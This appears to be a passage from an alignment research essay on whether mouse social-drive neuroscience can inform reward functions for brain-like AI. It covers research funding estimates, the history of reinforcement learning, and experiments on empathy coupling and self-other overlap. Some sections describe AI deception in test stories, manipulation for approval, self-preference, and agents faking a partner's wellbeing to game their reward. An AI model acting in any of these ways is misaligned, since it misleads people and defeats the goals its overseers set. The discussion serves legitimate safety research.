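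Hedging also partly answers the argument about time. The forecasts with the earliest dates mostly assume that LLMs will keep improving. If LLMs stall, those dates are probably wrong, and neuroscientists will have more time. Doubters are therefore too harsh when they treat architecture and timing as independent objections. For example, if there is a 20% chance that LLMs stall and a 20% chance overall that a brain project finishes in time, multiplying the two gives a 4% chance that the research is both relevant and on time. But if the project has an 80% chance of finishing in time given that LLMs stall, the correct figure is 16%.

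Byrnes imagines researchers building a brain-like AI whose code has a slot labelled "reward function". At first they try obvious rewards, switch the system off when it misbehaves, and try again. This method becomes dangerous as the AI becomes more capable. If the researchers notice in time, they search the published literature for a reward function that will work, and Byrnes wants them to find one. He expects brain-like AI to go from modest abilities to superintelligence very quickly, so somebody has to write that literature beforehand.

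This is a good argument for having more people work on reward functions for brain-like AI, but a weaker one for new experiments on mice, because much of the work Byrnes describes is theory, pseudocode and plans for testing. A funder who accepts the argument could reasonably pay for ten more theorists before paying for new experiments.

### If AI development slows down

A slowdown in AI development would weaken the argument that brain research will come too late, even if LLMs turn out to be enough. How much it would help depends on its length. If a Superhuman AI Researcher would otherwise arrive in 2027, a voluntary pause of a few months would be too short to help even a circuit study that finishes in 2029.

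Even if a funder is more hopeful than Byrnes about a long delay, a slowdown would give everyone more time, including the hundreds of people working on LLMs. Brain research would gain the most from a delay of several years, because some of it can't finish sooner, while a short delay would mostly help work that can produce results in months. A funder counting on a slowdown would therefore do better to support small circuit studies than whole-brain maps, because the circuit studies need a much shorter delay to finish in time.

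## What a finding must do to change how AI is aligned

Suppose a laboratory finds the cells that make a mouse prefer a friend to a stranger. An engineer writing a reward function might still not know what to change. A funder can often foresee this before paying for the experiment by checking the research question against six conditions.

### Six conditions

A specific design decision must depend on the finding. In Byrnes's account of Anna and Ben, the predictor that learned from Anna's own pain stops learning while she watches Ben. An engineer who builds a similar predictor into an AI must decide whether to freeze it at such moments, and an experiment on whether animal brains do this would help with that decision. Research on laughter fails this condition. Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal notices mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, and Asterisk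 reports that researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. That rule would be easy to program, but people trying to build a safe AI don't need it for any decision they face.

The possible answers to a question must also lead to different designs. Byrnes thinks one circuit produces both sympathy and approval rewards. Suppose an engineer wants an AI that cares about people's welfare but not about their praise. If the brain uses two circuits, she can copy one and leave out the other, but if it uses one, she has to redesign it. She would write the same code whether the "friend" cells are in the medial preoptic area or a neighboring area.

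An engineer has to be able to write the finding as an algorithm or a training rule. Byrnes sets himself this standard in *Neuroscience things that confuse me right now*, where he asks how social instincts work "in sufficient detail that we could write the code". The songbird research comes close, since an engineer could program a reward for matching a remembered song and have the reward switch off in front of a mate. The claim that oxytocin promotes bonding falls short because it doesn't specify what the brain measures or how it uses the measurement.

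Researchers who apply this condition can reject a finding too early. Mineault and colleagues use three levels of description proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a brain solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. They warn that researchers who focus only on the first two may miss physical details that make the brain robust.

The finding should answer a question that behaviour or theory can't answer more easily. Watching a mouse is unlikely to reveal whether its pain predictor stopped learning for half a second, so researchers need recordings from neurons. But to find out how quickly a mouse tires of company, they can just count how often it presses a lever that opens a door to a companion. An engineer who wants an AI to value each extra paper clip less can rely on theory alone and set the reward to log(1 + n), where n is the number of paper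 clips. With natural logarithms, the second clip adds 0.41 and the hundred-and-first adds 0.01.

A finding has to arrive before engineers settle the AI's design, which may happen well before they finish building it. Researchers could start work now on cell groups that Dulac's laboratory has already identified. Copying a kind person's brain would come too late, because even Schons's optimistic date for a human brain emulation is the late 2040s.

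Finally, a finding should help safety more than capability. Mineault and colleagues prefer proposals that improve safety without drastically increasing what AI can do. A reward for compassion probably meets this standard, because a company could build a powerful system without one. A rule that explained how the cortex learns from so few examples would not, because it could make AI much more capable. Byrnes wants researchers to understand the steering subsystem first for the same reason.

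### Putting numbers on a question

The conditions can be combined into a rough estimate of what a question is worth:

value = T × R × D × W × B

T is the chance of an answer in time, R is the chance that somebody builds the kind of AI the answer applies to, D is the chance that the answer changes the design, W is the chance that the change works, and B is the benefit if the change works. Each probability assumes that the other events needed before it have happened. For example, T is the chance of an answer in time if companies end up building brain-like AI, which is higher than the overall chance.

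D is easy to overestimate. If engineers would freeze the pain predictor anyway, and there is a 70% chance that the experiment supports freezing it, D can be at most 30%. B also has to include any harm from speeding up AI. If that harm is larger than the safety benefit, B is negative, and making the research more likely to succeed increases the expected harm.

The table compares one experiment on the pain predictor with Marblestone and Payne's five brain maps. All the inputs are invented for illustration except the cost of the maps, which is close to the earlier estimates. Benefit is in arbitrary units.

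| Input | Pain-predictor experiment | Five whole-brain maps |
|---|---|---|
| T: answer in time | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| R: relevant AI built | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D: answer changes the design | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| W: change works | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B: benefit | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Value | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cost | $10 million | $200 million |
| Value per million dollars | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The maps have a higher D because they could help with thousands of questions, at least one of which might matter to an engineer. They have a lower T because researchers would still have to test the most promising circuits in living animals. On these numbers, the maps are worth twice as much in total, but the experiment is worth ten times as much per dollar.

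R, W and B are the same for both projects, so their values can't change which one ranks higher. They do affect whether either is worth funding, and R would matter a lot in a comparison with interpretability research, which applies to AI systems that already exist.

The ranking depends most on D for the narrow experiment. D could be 0.2 if engineers are waiting for the answer, or 0.002 if they would make the same choice whatever the result in mice. At 0.2, the experiment is worth 0.2 units per million dollars, forty times as much as the maps. At 0.002, it is worth 0.002 units per million dollars, less than the maps. The estimates of T matter less. The experiment would still be better value if T fell to 0.3 for the experiment or rose to 0.4 for the maps.

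Before debating how long an experiment will take, a funder should ask a few engineers what they would do with each possible result. Asking them might take a week and cost almost nothing.

If medical funders paid 90% of the cost of the maps, an alignment funder would get the same value per dollar from both projects. The formula also somewhat undervalues maps, because they would help researchers answer later questions faster, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

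### Whether dopamine and replay research changed AI

Past cases give some idea of how large D should be. In the three best-known examples from reinforcement learning, which people often cite as a success for brain-inspired AI, the AI method came before the neuroscience finding.

Temporal-difference learning adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it. A chess program can use it to learn that a position is bad as soon as the next position looks worse, without waiting to lose the game. Rich Sutton published the general method in 1988. Researchers only later recognised the same kind of error signal in recordings of dopamine neurons, so the dopamine findings can't have inspired the method. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the best-known account of the match in 1997.

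Animal psychology did have some influence. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto were trying to explain how animals learn to associate a signal with a reward, and they published a model of this in 1981. By then they had most of the relevant animal data, but they still lacked a clear statement of the problem a learning machine has to solve, and they needed several more years to work that out.

Experience replay has a similar history. *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991) tested it as one of three ways to speed up slow learning algorithms. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) described a simulated creature that had to find food while avoiding obstacles and enemies. The standard algorithms used each experience once and threw it away. Lin considered this wasteful because some experiences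 are rare and others, such as injuries, are harmful to repeat. His creature stored its experiences and replayed them.

Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published the classic evidence for replay in the brain in 1994. Cells in a rat's hippocampus that had been active together while the rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept. Neuroscientists had seen a hint of this in 1989, but Lin's stated reason for using replay was to make learning efficient. He also proposed replaying events in reverse order, so that credit for a reward would spread back more quickly to the actions that led to it. Neuroscientists reported reverse replay in resting rats in 2006.

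*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a DeepMind system trained on seven games using replay. The paper credits replay to a 1993 report by Lin and cites no neuroscience. The researchers used replay because consecutive frames of a game are very similar, and training on a random mixture of old and new frames is more stable.

Two years later, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues extended the system to 49 games. They now called replay "biologically inspired" and cited two papers on the hippocampus alongside Lin. Google Research's blog post *From Pixels to Actions* called replay "neurobiologically inspired". Marblestone's description of the system as partly a digital echo of hippocampal replay fits these later accounts better than the original paper.

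A reference list doesn't show everything that influenced a piece of work, though. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind and co-wrote the 2015 paper, had studied the hippocampus as a neuroscientist. Knowing that brains replay experiences may have made his company more willing to try a twenty-year-old idea. If so, neuroscience contributed to the work, but much less than if it had supplied the idea.

The next improvement is harder to classify. The original system replayed stored experiences at random. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues suggested favouring the most useful ones and pointed to a computer science method from 1993. In 2015 they also mentioned evidence that the hippocampus favours important events. Later that year, *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) tested the idea by replaying experiences with large prediction errors more often. The new system beat the old one on 41 of 49 games. Neuroscience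 may have encouraged this work, but engineers had already suggested it for their own reasons. Even if neuroscience deserves all the credit, it made the AI more capable without making it safer.

Distributional reinforcement learning is the clearest case. An ordinary system learns only the average reward to expect, so it treats a guaranteed reward of 5 the same as an even chance of 0 or 10. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind showed that a system could do better by learning the whole distribution of possible rewards.

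One version of the method uses many predictors, some more optimistic than others. Suppose a predictor changes in proportion to its error, at rate a when the reward is better than expected and at rate b when it is worse. With an even chance of 0 or 10, its prediction v stops drifting when

a(10 − v) = bv

which gives v = 10a/(a + b). If a is three times b, the predictor settles at 7.5, and if b is three times a, it settles at 2.5. Together the predictors describe the gamble much better than a single 5 would.

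In 2020 Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard reported that some dopamine neurons in mice responded to a medium-sized reward as if it were better than expected, and others as if it were worse. The researchers knew to look for this variety because an AI method already used it.

### A case where the brain came first

Neuroscience more clearly influenced convolutional networks, which for years were the standard design for recognising images. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found around 1960 that cells early in a cat's visual system each respond to simple patterns in one small part of the scene. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network on their work in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a practical version in 1989. The Atari system also used a convolutional network, and Mnih and colleagues credited Hubel and Wiesel.

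| Method | AI version | Brain finding | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | about 1960 | brain, by about 20 years |
| Temporal-difference learning | 1988 | 1997 | AI, by 9 years |
| Experience replay | 1991 | 1994 | AI, by 3 years |
| Distributional reinforcement learning | 2017 | 2020 | AI, by 3 years |

Even here, engineers ignored much of the biology. They gave the network identical pattern detectors at every position in the image, though the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded varied a great deal. This left fewer weights to learn, which made the networks far easier to train. The finding also took about twenty years to become a design, and nearly thirty to become a practical one. AI researchers work much faster now, but a delay that long would extend well past the 2036 limit.

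Experts disagree about how much credit neuroscience deserves for progress in AI. The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), describe machine learning as inspired in many ways by the brain's architecture, starting with the perceptron, a simple neural network from the 1950s. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, John von Neumann's 1945 plan for the modern computer cited only one work, a founding paper of computational neuroscience. The same article predicts that AI's recent move away from neuroscience will continue.

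Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. The dates support him on reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence about social rewards, because none of the four cases is about what to reward. Still, a D of 0.5 is far too high for an ordinary neuroscience question.

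In the three reinforcement-learning cases, neuroscientists could recognise an algorithm in the brain because somebody had already written it down. This also suggests a better way to plan experiments. For social rewards, theorists could first write several candidate algorithms that an engineer might use, and laboratories could then run experiments to distinguish between them. Byrnes's pseudocode would be one candidate, and Millidge's view that empathy arises without a special mechanism would be another. They differ on whether the pain predictor needs to stop learning.

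### Why Byrnes dropped the superior colliculus

In September 2026, Byrnes deleted an item from *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list*, which he had posted in October 2025 for readers who wanted to help with his research. The item, listed under "Hard problems", was to work towards reverse-engineering the superior colliculus, the innate visual system in the midbrain. He deleted it because he now thinks the parts of the superior colliculus he doesn't already understand well enough are "not helpful for AGI safety".

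He didn't drop it for being too hard. His "Extremely hard problems" still included reconciling the research on human personality with his theory of social instincts, which he had started working on. He also kept the question of how circuits like the one for compassion might produce anger, and reported good progress on it.

Researchers can study the superior colliculus, too. A reader of the list described a possible mechanism for noticing movement, in which cells that respond to one part of the scene excite one another and suppress the rest, so that attention goes to the moving object. An engineer could program that, but she could also train an ordinary network to detect movement or faces, and she would have no reason to prefer the brain's method. Byrnes doesn't spell out his reasoning, but it is probably close to this. His theory needs a signal for "there is a person here" and doesn't much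 depend on how the brain computes it.

Other questions about the same region might still pass the test. The US National Eye Institute's announcement *NIH researchers discover a new face-detecting brain circuit* (2024) describes a circuit in primates that detects faces quickly and passes through the superior colliculus. It also reports that the response to faces there depends on the visual cortex. This poses a problem for a theory in which crude innate detectors teach the cortex what to care about. If the detector can't work until the cortex has learned something, an engineer copying the design would have to train the AI's vision first and switch on its social rewards later. Where the detector sends its signals also matters for Byrnes's proposed search for the "thinking of a conspecific" flag.

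## Whether human-like social drives would make an AI behave well

An engineer who copies a social drive from the brain assumes that it will do in a machine what it does in people. That assumption could be wrong even if neuroscientists describe the circuit perfectly. People's social drives develop during a long childhood among others of roughly equal power, and they still don't prevent cruelty.

### The argument from kind people

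Some people are wise and kind, and their brains learn from innate rewards. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes treats this as an existence proof that a reward function based on human social instincts could work in principle.

He also puts the argument as a dilemma. If people can build a system that eventually leads to a good future, then AIs that resemble people closely enough could presumably build one too. If people can't, the future looks bad whichever kind of AI they make.

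Human-like drives have a track record, which other plans lack. Byrnes is unnerved that an AI with chosen desires planted directly in it would be unlike any agent that has ever existed. But the human track record shows only that a good outcome is possible, and the argument depends heavily on what counts as "closely enough". A kind person also had parents, a body and years among other children, while an AI with a copied reward function might have none of these.

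Copying an AI also changes the risk. Suppose 1% of people (an invented number) would abuse great power. Among a million people, about 10,000 would abuse it and the other 990,000 could try to stop them. If a company trains one human-like AI and runs a million identical copies, there is a 99% chance that they all behave well and a 1% chance that they all abuse their power together.

### Speed and the balance of power

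Byrnes's biggest concern is that human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society, with some balance of power. He thinks these conditions may have to hold for as long as the agent runs, and he worries that AI developers can't provide them.

An AI's thinking speed matters because approval reward, the innate pleasure of seeming to please someone, depends on other people's reactions. If an AI thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, a friend's ten-second pause lasts almost three hours from the AI's point of view. The AI could imagine her reaction in the meantime, as people do. But its picture of her might become less and less accurate, because it would so rarely be corrected by her real reactions.

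People usually have to earn approval because they have limited power over each other. An office worker can't control what her colleagues think of her or get rid of everyone who dislikes her. Dictators have fewer limits, and many surround themselves with flatterers. A superhuman AI with a drive for approval could manipulate people into admiring it.

Engineers could respond by slowing the AI down and running several rival systems of similar strength. But a slow AI would be less useful, and Byrnes expects a single superintelligence to pull far ahead of everything else, which would end any balance between rivals. His objection is weaker if progress is gradual and many systems stay roughly equal. Human-like drives would then be more likely to make an AI behave well.

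Adult social emotions may also take years of real-time conversation with real people to develop. An AI that needed an 18-year childhood and started it in 2027 would reach adulthood in 2045.

### Beings unlike oneself

People tend to feel more for other people than for apes, more for apes than for chickens, and almost nothing for microbes. If empathy depends on similarity, an AI with human-like empathy might care mostly about other AIs.

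Social feelings probably don't depend on similarity, however. Dogs bond with people and even goats, though neither looks, sounds or smells like a dog. People are fond of elephants and pandas largely because of how they look and move. This fits Byrnes's theory, in which crude detectors for faces, voices and movement trigger social feelings. An engineer could choose what the AI's detectors respond to and use an ordinary image classifier to pick out people.

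The classifier would have to be very accurate. An AI would be callous towards anyone it failed to recognise, and if it also responded to teddy bears or cartoon characters, it might look after them even when that harmed people. A face detector also wouldn't recognise someone the AI knows only through text.

LLMs already show a kind of favouritism, but it depends on what someone tells them they are. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models associated good things with themselves more than with others. When the researchers told a GPT model that it was Kingo, an AI they had made up, its preference switched to Kingo. The effect was slightly weaker in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Engineers might therefore be able to make an AI identify with people, but a user might undo this with one sentence. These tests measured associations, so they don't show what a model would give up for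 the identity it favours.

### Cruelty and psychopathy

The evidence on whether human-like social drives would make an AI behave well has to include cruel people as well as kind ones. Human drives produce psychopaths, and people with ordinary drives have kept slaves and run death camps.

Psychopathy may be easier to prevent in an AI than ordinary cruelty. If Byrnes is right that psychopathy comes from unusually low physiological arousal, an engineer could set the AI's arousal at a normal level. Cruelty would remain, because the circuit he proposes, when working normally, makes an enemy's pain rewarding. The engineer could make the AI treat everyone as a friend, but then it might find refusing a fraudster painful. Compassion, envy and anger may also develop together, so that removing one damages the others.

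People disagree about whether a kind person would stay kind with superhuman powers. Some would trust a few carefully chosen individuals with them, while others think such power would corrupt anyone. Engineers could leave the drive for status out of an AI, which might help, but there is no human example to check this against.

LLMs have learned from the writing of cruel people as well as kind ones, and further training can bring out the worse traits. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of examples and gave them personality questionnaires. Differences between the models accounted for 52% of the variation in scores for psychopathy and 68% for Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), but only 5% on one measure of honesty. A model's questionnaire answers may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour.

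### Hinton's maternal instinct

In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested a different drive, maternal instinct. He argued at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should build something like it into AI. Asterisk reports that he had become more optimistic about alignment because maternal instinct lets a baby strongly influence a far more intelligent and powerful mother.

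Two other speakers at the conference disagreed. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that protects human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax, preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AI.

Hinton's idea answers one of Byrnes's worries, since maternal care works despite a huge imbalance of power. But a good mother often overrules her baby, and most adults wouldn't want an AI to treat them that way. Mothers also care mainly about their own young, and in some species, including mice, they sometimes kill their own young. An engineer would have to copy the care without the favouritism and make sure the AI leaves people free to make their own decisions.

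Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks it could become a real research programme, built on cross-species comparisons like those in his brain-mapping plan.

### Agents that share each other's needs

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they argued that a robot with real feelings would behave ethically if its feelings were always linked to those of others.

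Man later tested a simple version of the link. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used reinforcement learning to train agents that need energy. In the simplest experiment, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and the agent with the food gets a reward whenever its total need, D, falls:

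D = own need + w × partner's need

A need is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Suppose the agent has high energy and its partner has low energy. If w is 0.5, feeding the partner lowers D by about 1.47. It also leaves the agent with a 10% chance of running low itself, which raises D by about 0.29 on average, so the net drop is about 1.18. If w is 0, feeding the partner only raises D, and the agent does better to eat.

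Yoshida and Man ran four versions 20 times each. The agent had no information about its partner, could observe the partner's need, had its own need coupled to the partner's, or had both the information and the coupling. It learned to share only in the two coupled versions. With coupling alone, it couldn't see when its partner was hungry, so it passed food far more often than necessary.

In a harder version, the agent had to carry food along a corridor and judge the partner's need from an outward sign, like a facial expression. Pairs survived for about 350 steps when the agent could only observe, 2,147 when it was only coupled, and 2,600 to 2,800 when it was coupled and could also observe. A partner that started at the ideal energy level would last 333 steps without food, so observation alone seems to have produced hardly any help.

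The agent learned to read the other agent's expressions from how its own needs affected its expressions. This worked because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same link between need and expression. An AI without a human body couldn't learn about people this way and would need some other source of information about their feelings.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same difference in a much smaller, hand-designed agent that does not learn. In a one-step version of the food task, the agent switched from eating to sharing once the coupling strength reached about 0.91. Sharing left it with 0.54 units of energy instead of 0.79, while its partner finished with 0.44 instead of 0.19. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed false information about the partner through it.

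Coupling didn't always make the agent help, either. In Sanyal's corridor task, the agent helped at a coupling strength of 0.25 or more when energy consumption was low. At medium and high consumption, it never delivered food in the 18 steps available, even at the maximum strength he tested.

These results are less surprising than they may sound, because an agent that gets no reward for its partner's welfare has little reason to help, however much it knows. Sanyal acknowledges that cutting the coupling removes the only way the partner can affect his agent's choices. But the experiments illustrate a real danger for alignment, which is that an AI could understand human suffering very well and still do nothing about it.

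### Training language models to treat others like themselves

Brain scans of unusually altruistic people show more overlap than usual between their responses to their own distress and to other people's. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to create a similar overlap in LLMs to make them more honest.

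They gave each model pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal the object and the model has to recommend a room to him. Training reduced the difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts:

loss = average of (activity for self − activity for Bob)²

Unlike training that rewards honest-looking text, this method uses a loss that doesn't score the answer. In the test story, the model and Bob both want an expensive object. Bob asks where it is, and the model can send him to the wrong room. The researchers trained each model five times and tested every version on 250 variations of this story.

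| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When told to be honest | After training | General ability score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26, 7.30 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81, 8.40 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96, 8.50 |

The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a drop from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral. The final rates are similar, but the starting rates differ by more than 20 percentage points, so the size of the improvement seems to depend on details of the test.

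The two larger models also stopped deceiving entirely in a new story about a treasure hunt. Mistral still deceived 99.7% of the time. In a story about escaping from a locked room, the deception rates after training were 59% for Mistral, 6.6% for Gemma and 0.5% for CalmeRys.

It's not clear that the models became honest. In the burglar story, a model that had learned to name the room with the valuable object would get a perfect score. The researchers compared their method with asking the model to be honest, but not with ordinary training on honest answers, which might have worked just as well. Gemma's results are also puzzling, because its deception rate fell by 90 percentage points but the main measure of overlap didn't change. The researchers found an increase in overlap only when they looked at a different set of layers. Nobody outside AE Studio, the company behind the work, seems to have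 published a replication.

Too much overlap would also make an AI useless, because it might respond to your request for a sandwich by making one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether the models could still say where Bob believed an object was. Mistral and Gemma got every answer right, and CalmeRys got 95%. These results suggest that the models could still track simple beliefs, but they don't show whether the models could tell their own goals from a user's.

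The researchers also tried the method on a small reinforcement-learning agent that earned rewards for luring another agent into a trap. They kept rewarding deception while training for overlap, and the agent still ended up behaving more like an honest one. An obvious next test is to stop the overlap training, keep rewarding deception, and see whether and how quickly the agent returns to its old behaviour. Byrnes's theory predicts that it would, because he thinks a brain needs a special mechanism to avoid unlearning empathy.

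### What changes when the agent is more capable

Marblestone warns that the brain's method of steering itself might not work for a superintelligence, and this warning applies to all of these experiments. Yoshida and Man's agent can relieve its partner's need only by feeding it. A more capable agent could find other ways to lower the need it perceives. It could force the partner to look content, avoid looking at it, or change the part of itself that reads expressions.

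Researchers could test this now by adding a button that makes the partner look well fed without feeding it. If coupled agents pressed the button, and stronger agents found it sooner, that would be strong evidence against simply copying the drive. If they kept delivering food, that would be encouraging, but a superintelligence might still find a trick that none of the test agents could.

These experiments would be cheap and wouldn't require mice. Their results would also help a funder estimate W, the chance that a design change works, before spending millions of dollars on the biology.

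## How much of the mouse's social-drive circuitry is known, and what remains

Neuroscientists can make a mouse seek company, care for pups, attack or mate by switching on particular cells in or near its hypothalamus. They know much less about the rules those cells follow, which an engineer would need to turn the finding into an algorithm.

Progress on a circuit can be measured on four levels:

1. Cells identified: researchers know which neurons are active during the behaviour and can find the same type in another animal.
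2. Shown to be causal: switching the cells on produces the behaviour, and switching them off reduces it.
3. Inputs and outputs traced: researchers know which cells send signals to the circuit and which receive signals from it.
4. Computation written as equations: somebody can calculate the circuit's output from its inputs.

### Loneliness, from the first test to the wiring

The clearest example comes from Dulac's laboratory. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked whether a mouse's brain tracks social contact the way it tracks food.

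The team first took adult female mice that lived with their sisters, kept each one alone for up to five days, then reunited pairs of sisters for ten minutes and timed their contact. Longer isolation led to more contact, with no further increase after day five. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. The isolated mice weren't more anxious or more interested in objects, so they seemed to want company specifically. According to The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, the team left out males because mating and aggression would have competed with the need for company.

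To find the cells, the researchers watched neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus through a miniature microscope. This nucleus is in the same part of the hypothalamus where Byrnes places his "thinking of a conspecific" flag. Some neurons, called isolation neurons, were active while the mouse was alone, went quiet as soon as another mouse joined her, and started again when that mouse left. Others, called reunion neurons, did the opposite. The more active a mouse's isolation neurons were, the more contact she sought afterwards. Neither group responded in the same way to food, pups or an unfamiliar female.

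The researchers then identified the types of these cells. They used mice with a genetic switch that permanently marks any neuron active around the time of a drug injection, and injected the drug during isolation. A separate stain showed which neurons had just been active during a reunion. They compared the genes active in these cells with an atlas of the region and matched the isolation neurons to one excitatory type. About 80% of the reunion neurons were inhibitory, which means they make other cells less likely to fire.

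To test causation, the researchers next used optogenetic stimulation to switch on the marked isolation neurons in mice that already had plenty of company. The mice sought more contact. Stimulation before a meeting also increased contact during it, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. The mice avoided a chamber where they received the stimulation, so the activity is probably unpleasant. Switching the neurons off made lonely mice seek less contact.

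Switching on the reunion neurons also made lonely mice seek less contact, and the mice preferred the chamber where the neurons were switched on. But switching them off during a reunion didn't make the mice seek more contact. The researchers may have marked too few of the cells, or the brain may have another way to detect that the mouse has had enough company.

Tracing with modified viruses showed that the isolation neurons receive signals from 12 brain areas and that some of the reunion neurons connect to them directly. Stimulating the isolation neurons' fibres to the lateral habenula made mice avoid a place but didn't make them more sociable, while stimulating their fibres to the arcuate nucleus reduced eating. A drug that blocks oxytocin receptors, given during isolation, reduced contact afterwards, so the need for company also depends on oxytocin.

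A mouse can tell that she is alone mainly by touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider became as lonely as mice in separate cages, and blind mice behaved like sighted ones. Lonely mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and after 30 trips through the cloth tunnel they sought less contact with other mice. The cloth quietened more than 90% of the isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons.

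The mouse's social-drive circuit seems to track gentle touch, which for a wild mouse nearly always means that other mice are nearby. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the circuit into an AI, because an AI with an exact copy would find being stroked rewarding and could get that reward without doing anything for anyone.

Liu and colleagues explain the circuit in words and a diagram. A simple equation for it might be

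alone: dN/dt = (1 − N)/τ₁

in contact: dN/dt = −N/τ₂

N is the need for company, from 0 to 1, and τ₁ and τ₂ set how fast it rises and falls. If τ₁ is 1.5 days and τ₂ is 20 minutes, N reaches 0.49 after one day alone and 0.96 after five, then drops to 0.05 after an hour of contact. These values roughly match the mice's behaviour, but many other equations would too.

An engineer would also have to decide how to define the reward. She could subtract points in proportion to N or give points whenever N falls. The experiments fit both options, because mice dislike the activity of isolation neurons and like the activity of reunion neurons. But an agent rewarded only for falls in N could earn more by repeatedly leaving its companions and coming back. *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* (2026), a review, says that animals regulate the quality of their contact as well as the quantity, so the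 equation would need another term for quality.

Byrnes already expected loneliness to have its own circuit, so these results support his general picture more than his theory of compassion. The reunion neurons also don't look much like the flag he proposes, since a general detector of other mice should respond to strangers and pups too.

### Parenting

Parenting involves many more cell groups. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes a network spread across the brain with its hub in the medial preoptic area. Neurons there that make the neuropeptide galanin are the best studied. Destroying these neurons makes mice care less for pups, while activating them makes males less aggressive and leads both sexes to groom pups. Another review, *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, describes two-way connections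 between the galanin neurons and regions that handle pheromones, hormones and dopamine.

One group of neurons in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region near the hypothalamus, promotes attacks on pups. This group and a group of care-promoting neurons in the preoptic area inhibit each other. A mouse's reproductive state shifts the balance between them.

The strength of a signal can matter as much as which cells produce it. When researchers gently stimulated one group of neurons in the medial amygdala of male mice, the mice groomed pups, but stronger stimulation of the same neurons could make the mice kill pups. An engineer who copied this circuit knowing only that these cells promote grooming might build a dangerous system.

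Hormones also change what the cells do. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, a 2025 preprint by Logeman, Horvath and colleagues from Dulac's laboratory, describes neurons that respond to pups only in mothers. Activating these neurons in virgin females made the females fetch pups sooner and crouch over them for longer. Silencing them in mothers had no notable effect, perhaps because other cells can do the same job. The neurons have oxytocin receptors in mothers but almost none in virgins. An oxytocin-like drug strongly excited them in brain slices from mothers and had no effect in slices from virgins.

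Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025) report in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* that hunger and the female reproductive cycle act on neurons in the preoptic area to change how mice treat pups.

The biggest gap, and the one that matters most for alignment, is how signals from infants become rewarding, which Jamieson and Kohl say is still an open question. Female rats press a lever to get access to pups, sometimes more often than they press it for cocaine. In a longstanding model, the preoptic area makes pups rewarding by activating dopamine neurons. In virgin female mice, these neurons are most active when the mouse touches a pup, and their activity falls as she gets better at fetching pups. That looks like learning from a reward, but it doesn't explain how the brain computes the reward.

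### Aggression

Research on aggression has gone furthest towards equations. Stimulating certain neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus makes a male mouse attack, and silencing them stops natural attacks. Strangely, few of these neurons are active only during attacks. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for a pattern in the whole group by fitting equations to recordings from six mice. In simplified form, the equations were

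x(next moment) = A x(now) + B u + c

Here x is a list of seven or eight numbers that summarise the neurons' activity, and u is the sensory input, estimated from the other mouse's distance and direction. A, B and c are constants fitted by computer. The full model switches between three or four sets of these constants.

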